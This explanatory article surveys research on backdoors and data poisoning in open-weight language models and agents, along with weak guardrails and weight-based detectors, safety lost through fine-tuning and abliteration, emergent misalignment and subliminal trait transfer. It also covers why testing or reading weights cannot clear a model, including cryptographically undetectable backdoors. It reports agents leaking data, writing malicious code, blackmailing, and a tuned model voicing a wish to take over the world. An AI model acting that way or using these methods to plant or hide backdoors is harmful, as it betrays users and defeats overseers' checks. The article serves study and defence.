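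In the tool-use version, a tool that appeared to keep compliance logs returned the malicious instruction, and about 200 of the 4,000 records were poisoned. The student then leaked data in every test task that contained the instruction. On the web tasks the figure was 91.7 per cent, even though other models had already filtered the records for quality. Before training, the same text had succeeded in 17 per cent of the tool-use tasks and 41 per cent of the web tasks, so the student was already vulnerable, and training on the teacher's mistakes made it much more so. The researchers use this comparison to answer the objection that the attack is only prompt injection, since the trigger is the injected text itself.

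An honest fine-tuner who uses other people's data, or lets a teacher model browse the open web, can publish a backdoored model without knowing it. People choosing a model on a hub therefore have less reason to rely on the publisher's good reputation.

### What the defences caught

Boisvert and colleagues tested the poisoned data on four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. None caught more than 8 per cent of the malicious examples in the directly poisoned data. The most sensitive, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8 per cent of the harmless shop records because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers. Guardrail models classify a message largely by its content, and it is normal for a shop's tool call to contain a customer's address. The poisoned call was malicious because of where it sent the address and because nobody had asked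 for it.

A model called AprielGuard did much better on the web data from the poisoned environment, where the injected instruction was in the text. It caught 69.3 per cent of the poisoned examples and flagged no harmless ones. The researchers object that more than 370 poisoned examples would remain, enough for a backdoor. But that number lies between the 225 examples at which the attack began to work and the 454 at which it nearly always worked, so the filter might have left a much weaker backdoor. On the tool-use data, AprielGuard caught only 9.7 per cent of the poisoned examples.

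Guardrails that monitored the trained web agent while it ran had little effect. The better one reduced attack success from 91.7 to 84.6 per cent.

The researchers also tested a detector called Watch the Weights on the backdoored base models. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions of change, and flags any task that produces unusual activity along them. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 per cent of harmless tool-use tasks and 100 per cent of harmless web tasks, so it could not tell harmless web tasks from attacks. The detector needs a sample of normal work for comparison, and the researchers used substitutes because a real user would rarely have the ideal sample. It flagged airline bookings, for example, because most of the tool-use sample consisted of other kinds of request. It might do better with a closer sample, but the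 user would need examples from her own work that she knew to be clean.

### Why ten examples can be enough, or 100 too few

The number of poisoned examples matters most when an attacker can only slip a few into data that someone else has collected. Until recently, researchers expressed this number as a percentage of the training data. That suggested large models were safer, since even 0.1 per cent of a huge training set is more text than most attackers could plant.

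For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to train the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number needed probably doesn't grow with the amount of clean text because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more does little to correct what the model has learned about it.

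The same held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They did not test payloads that use tools, or whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

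Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, reported a much lower number in July 2026. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes her description of a preliminary test, in which she fine-tuned a model to change how it wrote variable names in JavaScript. The change persisted even when she told the model to use the other style. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that would let an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. Digital Trends reports that this took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, and that larger models were easier to poison. It gives no success rate and mentions no trigger, so the model may have learned to write the flaw in general, rather than only under specific conditions as with a backdoor in the strict sense. The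 result is good evidence that the attack is cheap, but weaker evidence that ten examples are enough for a reliable and selective backdoor.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, published in early 2025, describes BadSeek, another attack that needs little data or computing power. Its author took an open seven-billion-parameter coding model and retrained only its first layer. That layer learned to pass on the internal signal it would have produced if the operator's instructions had included an extra line telling the model to add a malicious script to the web pages it wrote. The later layers were unchanged and responded as if someone had typed that line. The training used fewer than 100 example instructions and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the author didn't need to write any examples of malicious output.

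| Experiment | Training | Payload | Poisoned examples | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | From scratch | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size; 100 failed |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | Fine-tuning | Leak customer data | 100 | 97.1% of tasks; 40 gave 0% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Fine-tuning | Leak the user's goal | 454 | 99.1% of tasks; 225 the fewest with any effect |
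| Paxton-Fear, in Digital Trends | Fine-tuning | Insecure code | 10 | "Reliably", no rate given |
| BadSeek, in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* | First layer only | Malicious script in web pages | Under 100 | Demonstration, no rate given |

These counts are not directly comparable, because the payloads differ in how much the model has to learn. A coding model has already seen plenty of insecure code, so a few examples might be enough to make it write some, while an agent that leaks data has to call the right tool with the right arguments at the right moment. Success also depends on whether the payload is compatible with the task. When Boisvert and colleagues changed the web payload from leaking data to visiting the attacker's site, which interrupts the work, success fell to 69 per cent.

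The training also differs. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents through billions of words, whereas a fine-tuner uses a small set of examples aimed at one kind of task. BadSeek's author trained the layer directly on its internal signal, and each such example carries far more information than a sample of text. An "example" can also mean anything from one click on a web page to the full record of a customer's visit.

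Finally, the studies measure success differently. Souly and colleagues looked for a large rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, while Boisvert and colleagues counted tasks in which data left the system. On the shop tasks, an attacker would need 80 examples to have any success at all and about 100 to get the payload nearly every time. Model size also had an effect there. With 200 poisoned records, a three-billion-parameter model leaked data in 47 per cent of tasks, compared with more than 99 per cent for models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. A defender can't treat any of these numbers as a safe limit for their own data.

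### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A developer who downloads a finished coding model will probably run it unchanged, leaving any backdoor intact. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own purposes might hope the extra training will remove the backdoor.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues made researchers doubt that safety training removes backdoors. For *Sleeper Agents*, they planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude and then applied the usual safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalise the misbehaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad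 behaviour harder to find.

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, describes rebuilding one of the experiments with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, with mixed results. The models answered normally until a trigger appeared, then repeated a hostile sentence. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, and separately on helpful answers in the style of a pirate. Across three versions of the large model, training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one and failed on the other two. Training on pirate answers removed it from all three but somewhat reduced the models' general ability, and the backdoor returned when the researchers trained these models to talk normally again. Nothing they tried removed the backdoor from one version of the small model.

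Some of these results were the opposite of the original paper's. The researchers concluded that backdoors that survive further training are probably harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* had suggested, and that the outcome depends heavily on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). Three backdoored models made by other people lost their backdoors easily. Clean fine-tuning also removed the voice-activated backdoor that Krčo and colleagues had made.

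In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues published the closest study of agents. They put a backdoor into three Qwen coding models so that a comment in a code file would trigger the theft of a credentials file. They then trained the models as an honest developer would, first on thousands of successful coding sessions and then by reinforcement learning. The first stage reduced attack success from 100 per cent to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion model and 7 per cent in the 30-billion model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 per cent respectively.

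They explain the erosion with an approximation for a single step of clean training. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the backdoor is strong, and let $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ be the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, each pointing the way that raises its loss fastest. After a step of size $\eta$ that lowers the clean loss,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}.$$

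Honest training weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, because the product is then negative and the backdoor loss rises, and strengthens it if they point the same way. The gradients were opposed at the start in all three models, but an attacker can change this before publishing a model. When the researchers did so, the attack on the 7-billion-parameter model still succeeded 74 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. Attack success improved less on the other two models.

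Boisvert and colleagues' figure of over 90 per cent after clean fine-tuning seems inconsistent with the 7 to 20 per cent that Zhan and colleagues reported. One probable reason is that Boisvert and colleagues started with models trained on a very high share of poisoned data, which would have made the backdoors stronger, and Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survive better. Boisvert and colleagues also counted a whole task as a success if the agent leaked data at any point, while Zhan and colleagues scored only one response to each triggered input. Even the lower rates could be serious in use, because an agent that leaks credentials in 20 per cent of triggered responses would leak them at least once in ten such responses about 89 per cent of the time, if the responses were independent.

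In one case, implanting the backdoor made the model much worse at coding. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 standard coding problems before and 20 afterwards. A developer who compared it with the original would notice that something was wrong, but not necessarily what. The backdoor that Syros and colleagues implanted also damaged coding ability, and they needed a second stage of training to repair it.

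A defender can also use training to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues planted a second, known backdoor on top of the unknown one, then trained the model to ignore the known trigger. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and this training removed almost all of the rest. When the attacker had installed several backdoors together, planting another erased only about 36 per cent, but the training again removed most of the others. The model's internal activity still showed traces of the old trigger after the behaviour had gone.

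This is the most encouraging result for defenders, but it comes from tests on one model with eight billion parameters, against attackers who had not prepared for the treatment. The researchers could measure success because they knew the original triggers. A company treating a downloaded model doesn't know them, so it can't tell whether the treatment worked.

### Whether anyone has found one in public use

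Researchers made all of these backdoors themselves, and none of the studies reports finding a malicious one in the weights of a model that other people were using. Matsuoka's review found no public case of a dormant implant causing widespread destruction. Matsuoka also warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence that a particular published model is malicious. A reader commenting on the BadSeek article makes that mistake, claiming that open models "definitely" contain such backdoors because Anthropic had built some as an experiment.

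The lack of known cases has two plausible explanations. Criminals have had easier methods, such as the altered templates and loading scripts on Hugging Face, and people may fail to notice backdoors in weights. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that nobody has tools that reliably detect tampering in a model, even when its weights are public. Semgrep sells security software and has a commercial interest in the problem, but the false alarms in Boisvert and colleagues' tests also suggest that detection is unreliable.

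Some backdoored weights are already public and labelled as backdoored. BadSeek's creator put the model on Hugging Face so that others could look for the change, and the team that recreated the *Sleeper Agents* experiment published its models there too. Anyone can download these weights, merge them into another model and publish the result without the label.

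## Safety lost through tuning without any attacker

Even if the person who uploaded the developer's coding model is honest, trained it on good programming examples and added no backdoor, the model may still carry out commands that the original would have refused. The training that improved its programming may also have weakened its safeguards.

### Why later training weakens refusal

A language model learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples of refusals, and later training can undo that learning. If a fine-tuner's data consists of thousands of requests that the model should carry out, every training step favours compliance. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the resulting loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose an old skill while it learns a new one.

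Refusal is especially easy to lose because it depends so much on the first few words of a response. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that whenever Llama-3.1-8B refused a harmful web task, it began with "I cannot". After the researchers tuned it on ordinary agent tasks, it gave high probabilities to words that start a task instead. Because a model chooses each word based on the words before it, a response that starts a task usually continues it. When the researchers forced the tuned model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent. They then had another model search for better openings, which raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68.3 per cent while reducing ordinary performance by only 1.8 per cent.

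Researchers first measured this loss of safety in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises an experiment in which tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most harmful requests, including kinds the examples did not cover. Tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though by less. In *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues removed core safeguards from GPT-4 with 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones. A version tuned on two harmless datasets, one after the other, answered 81 per cent of harmful requests, although some requests had to be reworded first.

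Tuning on specialist data can also make a model less safe. In *SafeCOMM* (2025), tuning on telecommunications data raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers on one test from 5 to 36.7 per cent. Two other models had gone through continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of raw text) with no safety training afterwards, and their rates were in the mid-to-high 70s.

### Models tuned to act as agents

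Hahm and colleagues tuned five models on records of agents doing harmless work, then gave them harmful tasks, such as sharing files illegally. The table shows results before and after tuning. The researchers also tested the three open models on code, but the table gives only the web results for those models.

| Model | Kind of task | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
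|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% | 2.4% → 22.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 5.5% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 3.0% → 7.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% | 41.1% → 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% | 50.8% → 83.9% |

All five models completed more harmful tasks after tuning, but not all for the same reason. Llama and Gemini refused far less often. Qwen refused more often than before but still completed four times as many harmful tasks, probably because it had previously lacked the skill with websites to finish them. The web results for Qwen and GLM don't fit the general pattern of falling refusal that Hahm and colleagues describe. Part of the increase in harm they measured came from the agents becoming more capable.

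In these tests, somebody asked for the harmful act. A developer doing honest programming work may never do that, but an agent that answers customers or reads email also takes requests from other people. Tuning can also change how an agent behaves when it has an opportunity to misbehave but nobody asks it to. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, in scenarios where an agent could leak information or resort to blackmail. The original model leaked information in 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 15.5 per cent for a version tuned on harmless records of tool use. Both versions scored zero on separate tests for scheming, so the change was confined to particular situations.

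Researchers tuned all of those agents themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face, using fixed prompts from 15 benchmarks. On a safety scale of 0 to 100, eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points below the official chat version. The average loss is 3.1 points if Meta's own raw base model, one of the eight, is excluded. Four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B scored an average of 0.7 points above their original. Two of the Llama models were tuned for tool calls and lost 1.1 and 5.7 points. A Qwen model tuned for the same purpose gained 18.5 points but also refused many more harmless requests.

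These models were small and chosen partly because their publishers had documented them well, so the results may make the hub's models as a whole look safer than they are. The results still suggest that the safety collapses of 2023 are a poor guide to a typical downloaded model. The loss of safety varies too much from model to model for a user to guess it from the model card.

### Narrow training with broad effects

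In 2025 Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world in response to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, which differs from a loss of refusal because nobody had asked the model for anything harmful.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result with GPT-4o and then tested twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on sound code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from damage that any fine-tuning causes. In one test, models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on sound code described ending the friendship, while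 the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

Only two of the twelve models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three more became misaligned in one run. The original finding also looks weaker on a fairer set of questions. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had picked afterwards, but about 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

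These figures suggest that training on insecure code would not cause emergent misalignment in the developer's nine-billion-parameter model, but other training data may affect smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which medical data produced misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and between 0 and 9 per cent in an 8-billion one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model sizes and even with the smallest adapters.

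There is also disagreement about what the experiments measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier evidence that the misalignment rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual scoring doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of the apparent rapid realignment from a few good examples depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out these lengths, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and realign it.

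Publishers can often avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found a point at which the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the narrow task and was not yet misaligned. Someone who downloads the finished model can't choose that point. These tests scored written answers, so they don't show that a misaligned model would misuse a shell. The more direct danger for a programmer is that a model trained on insecure code writes insecure code, which her agent then runs.

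### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, even if the fine-tuners first remove anything objectionable. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers give the teacher a preference, such as a liking for owls, and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that refers to the preference and tune the student on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl more often than one trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

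Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe the original explanation, which assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why that would matter. Suppose that acquiring the preference changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the table of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and

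$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's change, and usually move partly in the same direction, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, their tables $J$ differ and the guarantee no longer holds.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer between different models is possible but much weaker. Using Pythia-160M, a small research model, they counted the students that favoured the target animal more than any control student did. With identical starting models, 97 per cent of students did so, with a typical gain of 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19 per cent did, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

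Screening the examples one by one may not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, and the Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared, so no single list of numbers contained anything to remove. In OLMo, a second model family, the random numbers preserved only 5 to 36 per cent.

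The traits in these experiments are simple. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked on one of four models and failed with a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. A habit of leaking passwords on particular occasions is more complex still. The nearest evidence for agents again comes from *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, in which training on adversarial records of tool use raised the rate of leaking to about 24 per cent, and filtering the records made no meaningful difference. Harmless records alone had raised it to 15.5 per cent, so at most about 8.5 points could have come from something the filter missed.

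Models on a hub often share a base model, which makes traits more likely to transfer when one is trained on another's output. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on the output of an uncensored version of the same model could plausibly make it more likely to comply with harmful requests, even if the fine-tuner first deleted every harmful answer.

### What abliteration removes and what it leaves

The publisher of an abliterated model has weakened its safeguards on purpose and usually advertises this. Sometimes the advertisement is a lure, as with the trojans on Hugging Face. The edit doesn't teach the model anything. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which a similar edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

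Models usually still refuse some harmful requests after their refusal training is edited out. Young applied the same editing methods to older and newer releases from several model families and tested them on 972 harmful prompts. With methods that remove a refusal direction (abliteration), newer releases kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models keep more refusal when developers build safety into the first stage of training. The abliterated Llama that Han and Takahashi tested scored only 1.9 points below its original on safety. Abliteration can also affect behaviour unrelated to refusal. In one study that Young cites, edited models made more optimistic decisions in a task that had never provoked a refusal.

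The evidence that abliterated agents carry out more harmful tool instructions is indirect. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured activity along the refusal direction in five unedited models. In all five, activity was lower in cases where the model made unsafe tool calls. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the measure ranked them correctly 76 to 86 per cent of the time. Restoring activity to its ordinary chat level prevented between 13 and 90 per cent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. Removing the direction, as abliteration does, lowered refusal in chat for three models and raised it for the other two. Published abliterated models may behave more consistently, because a publisher would try many settings and keep the best, whereas the study's method automatically chose where to edit.

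*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested edited models as agents on authorised security tasks in a sandbox. It counted an action as unsafe if, for instance, the agent tried to leave the sandbox or take secrets it didn't need. An abliterated Qwen model took no unsafe actions in 150 runs, and an abliterated Llama model took them in 3.3 per cent of runs. Two uncensored Gemma models had rates of 0 and 5.3 per cent. The Llama model's main problem was incompetence, with tool failures in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original. These agents had legitimate work to do, so the low rates suggest that an edited model doesn't tend to take unsafe actions unprompted. They are little evidence of how it would respond to a harmful request.

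Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how abliterated agents and their originals respond to injected instructions. Abliteration could well make little difference when an injection looks innocent, such as a request to send a file to a particular address, because the original may not refuse it either. The original is more likely to refuse an injected order to wipe a disk, and in that case abliteration would remove a real, if unreliable, safeguard.

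### What ordinary tests can catch

Damage from honest tuning has no trigger, so it tends to appear whenever someone tries the relevant kind of task. An agent that leaks in 15.5 per cent of suitable cases would do so at least once in 20 independent trials about 97 per cent of the time. An agent with a backdoor would behave normally however many trials were run, if none of them contained its trigger.

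The trials need to include tools, because a tuned model could pass a safety test in chat and fail the same test as an agent. Gupta and colleagues tested five unedited models, which refused between 44 and 76 per cent of harmful requests in chat. When the researchers repeated each model's refused requests with tools available, the models made an unsafe call in 10 to 52 per cent of cases. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models refused fewer harmful tasks when tools were present, and fewer still when instructed to act.

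The original models also fail, so a useful test runs the original and the tuned model on the same tasks in the same harness. Twenty trials of each would not reliably distinguish a tuned model's leak rate of 15.5 per cent from the original's 4.6 per cent, but a couple of hundred usually would.

Attempts to repair a model can make its faults harder to find. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method that cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 to 3 per cent by changing the training data, but suitable prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three such remedies already in commercial use. All three reduced the misbehaviour, but the remaining misbehaviour appeared only in certain contexts, some of them harmless. A conscientious publisher can therefore create something close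 to a backdoor by accident and release the model because it passed their tests.

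## Why reading or testing a model cannot clear it

Before the developer connects her coding model to a shell, she can inspect every weight, since she has the whole file, and test the model on as many requests as she likes. Both checks can find faults, but neither can show that the model has no hidden behaviour.

### Reading the weights

In an ordinary program, a reviewer could search for the line that sends data to an outside address, then trace the conditions that lead to it. A language model's file doesn't have to contain the address as text, because the model can generate it when needed, using the same arithmetic that produces the rest of its output.

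Within a layer, each new number is roughly

$$y_i = \phi\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j\Big),$$

where the $x_j$ are numbers from the layer before, the $W_{ij}$ are weights, and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, each sum has 4,096 terms. The same weight contributes to its sum for every word the model reads or writes, whether the subject is databases or poetry, so nobody can look at a weight of 0.013 and say what it is for. A rule such as "behave differently in 2027" exists only in the combined effect of many weights, which is why, as Syros and colleagues note, people can't inspect weights directly as they would source code.

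Researchers can recover parts of what a model has learned, but no known method turns its weights into a complete list of the rules it follows. Arditi and colleagues found the direction that governs refusal by comparing a model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. They knew which behaviour they were looking for and could produce it at will, whereas the developer doesn't know what a hidden behaviour would be or what would trigger it.

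A tester can't try every input. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of only 20 tokens. A mathematical proof might cover them all at once, but it could be hard to find. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) points out that a language model can be rewritten as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Determining whether any input makes a circuit produce a particular forbidden output is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every circuit. A particular model might be easier than the worst case, but nobody appears to have produced such a proof for a model with billions of weights.

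The sabotage itself can be very small. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002 per cent of the parameters of Phi-2, or roughly 5,600 numbers out of 2.78 billion. After less than six minutes of work, the model produced a chosen marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Tanveer also compared the probabilities that the two models gave to all possible next tokens, using the KL divergence

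$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The average was 0.000015. Two copies of another model, GPT-2, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning had an average divergence of 0.0566, about 3,800 times as large.

Eight prompts are a small sample, and producing a marker word is much easier than stealing a password. A backdoored version of GPT-2, which is far smaller than Phi-2, had a divergence of 0.926 from its original, so these edits are not always subtle. But without the original for comparison, someone reading the altered Phi-2's weights would have had to find 5,600 slightly unusual numbers among nearly three billion.

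### What a clean test result establishes

Testing gives a definite result about the kind of request the tester used. Suppose a share $p$ of such requests would make the model misbehave. If the developer draws $n$ of them at random, the chance that the model passes every time is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

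The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, she can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on at most 0.03 per cent of such requests. At that rate, a model handling 500 requests a day would still fail about once a week.

Now suppose that the model has a backdoor and that its trigger turns up by chance in one request in a million. The probability of meeting it at least once in 10,000 tests is

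$$1 - (1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

or 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting it, she would need about three million tests. A service that handles a million requests a day would meet the trigger about once a day.

The developer makes perhaps 100 requests a day, so on average she would wait 27 years for the trigger to appear by chance. But an attacker who publishes a model doesn't need to target her in particular, and among 10,000 users like her, somebody would set off the backdoor about once a day. An attacker who knows that a company runs the model can also put the trigger in an email or a code file, however rarely it occurs naturally.

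Clean results therefore do little to change the odds that a model has such a backdoor. A model without one never shows this failure, and a model with one has a 99 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without showing it, so clean results multiply the odds by 0.99. If the developer first thought that one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, she should now put the figure at 0.99 in 1,000.

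These calculations also assume that the tests and the later requests come from the same population. If a backdoor activates only when the year is 2027, no number of tests run in 2026 will trigger it. A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary features. If three features each occur independently in one request in a hundred, all three occur together in one in a million, so a tester might see each of them many times without seeing all three at once. A trigger can also depend on the harness, as it did in some of Syros and colleagues' models, and Matsuoka concludes that tests in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different harness. Installing a new tool changes the harness, so strictly speaking the developer's bound no longer applies once she does so.

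A tester could search for triggers deliberately instead of sampling at random. This may find something that random tests would miss, but a failed search puts no upper bound on the risk, because nobody knows what share of the possible triggers it covered.

### What cryptographers mean by "undetectable"

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker could make a backdoor that no practical method, present or future, would find. They imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it alter any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company then sells this service to applicants.

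*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) summarises the two levels of auditor access used in the theory. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs, while a white-box auditor also has every weight and the training data. A white-box auditor can run every check a black-box auditor can, so showing that a backdoor survives white-box inspection is a stronger result.

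A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient auditor can distinguish a backdoored model $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained one $h$. In symbols, for every efficient auditor $A$,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

"Efficient" means the auditor's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks extremely fast as the attacker uses longer keys.

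Against black-box auditors, who can only query the model, the construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its possible signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves as before. When the attacker signs an input, the check overrides the classifier's output. Finding a trigger without the key would mean forging a signature, so no feasible number of tests would reveal the backdoor, however well chosen. This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which most of modern cryptography also assumes. An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check, because the attacker does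 not try to hide it.

The white-box result covers far fewer models. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights $g_i$ is random and training adjusts only the second set, $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random, but for a secret vector $k$, each product $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of each cosine and so reverses the classifier's decision. Detecting this pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so even a proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed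 data would not rule out the backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to language models. Their method turns the model into a Boolean circuit, adds a second, malicious model and a check for a secret in the input, scrambles the result and turns it back into a network. The scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is meant to hide which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Text, unlike numerical input, has no unimportant last digits in which to hide the secret, so the researchers assume that the attacker can hide it in the wording, perhaps in a pattern of spelling mistakes. They call the constructions purely theoretical. The honest model in their comparison has also been obfuscated, which nobody does to the models on Hugging Face.

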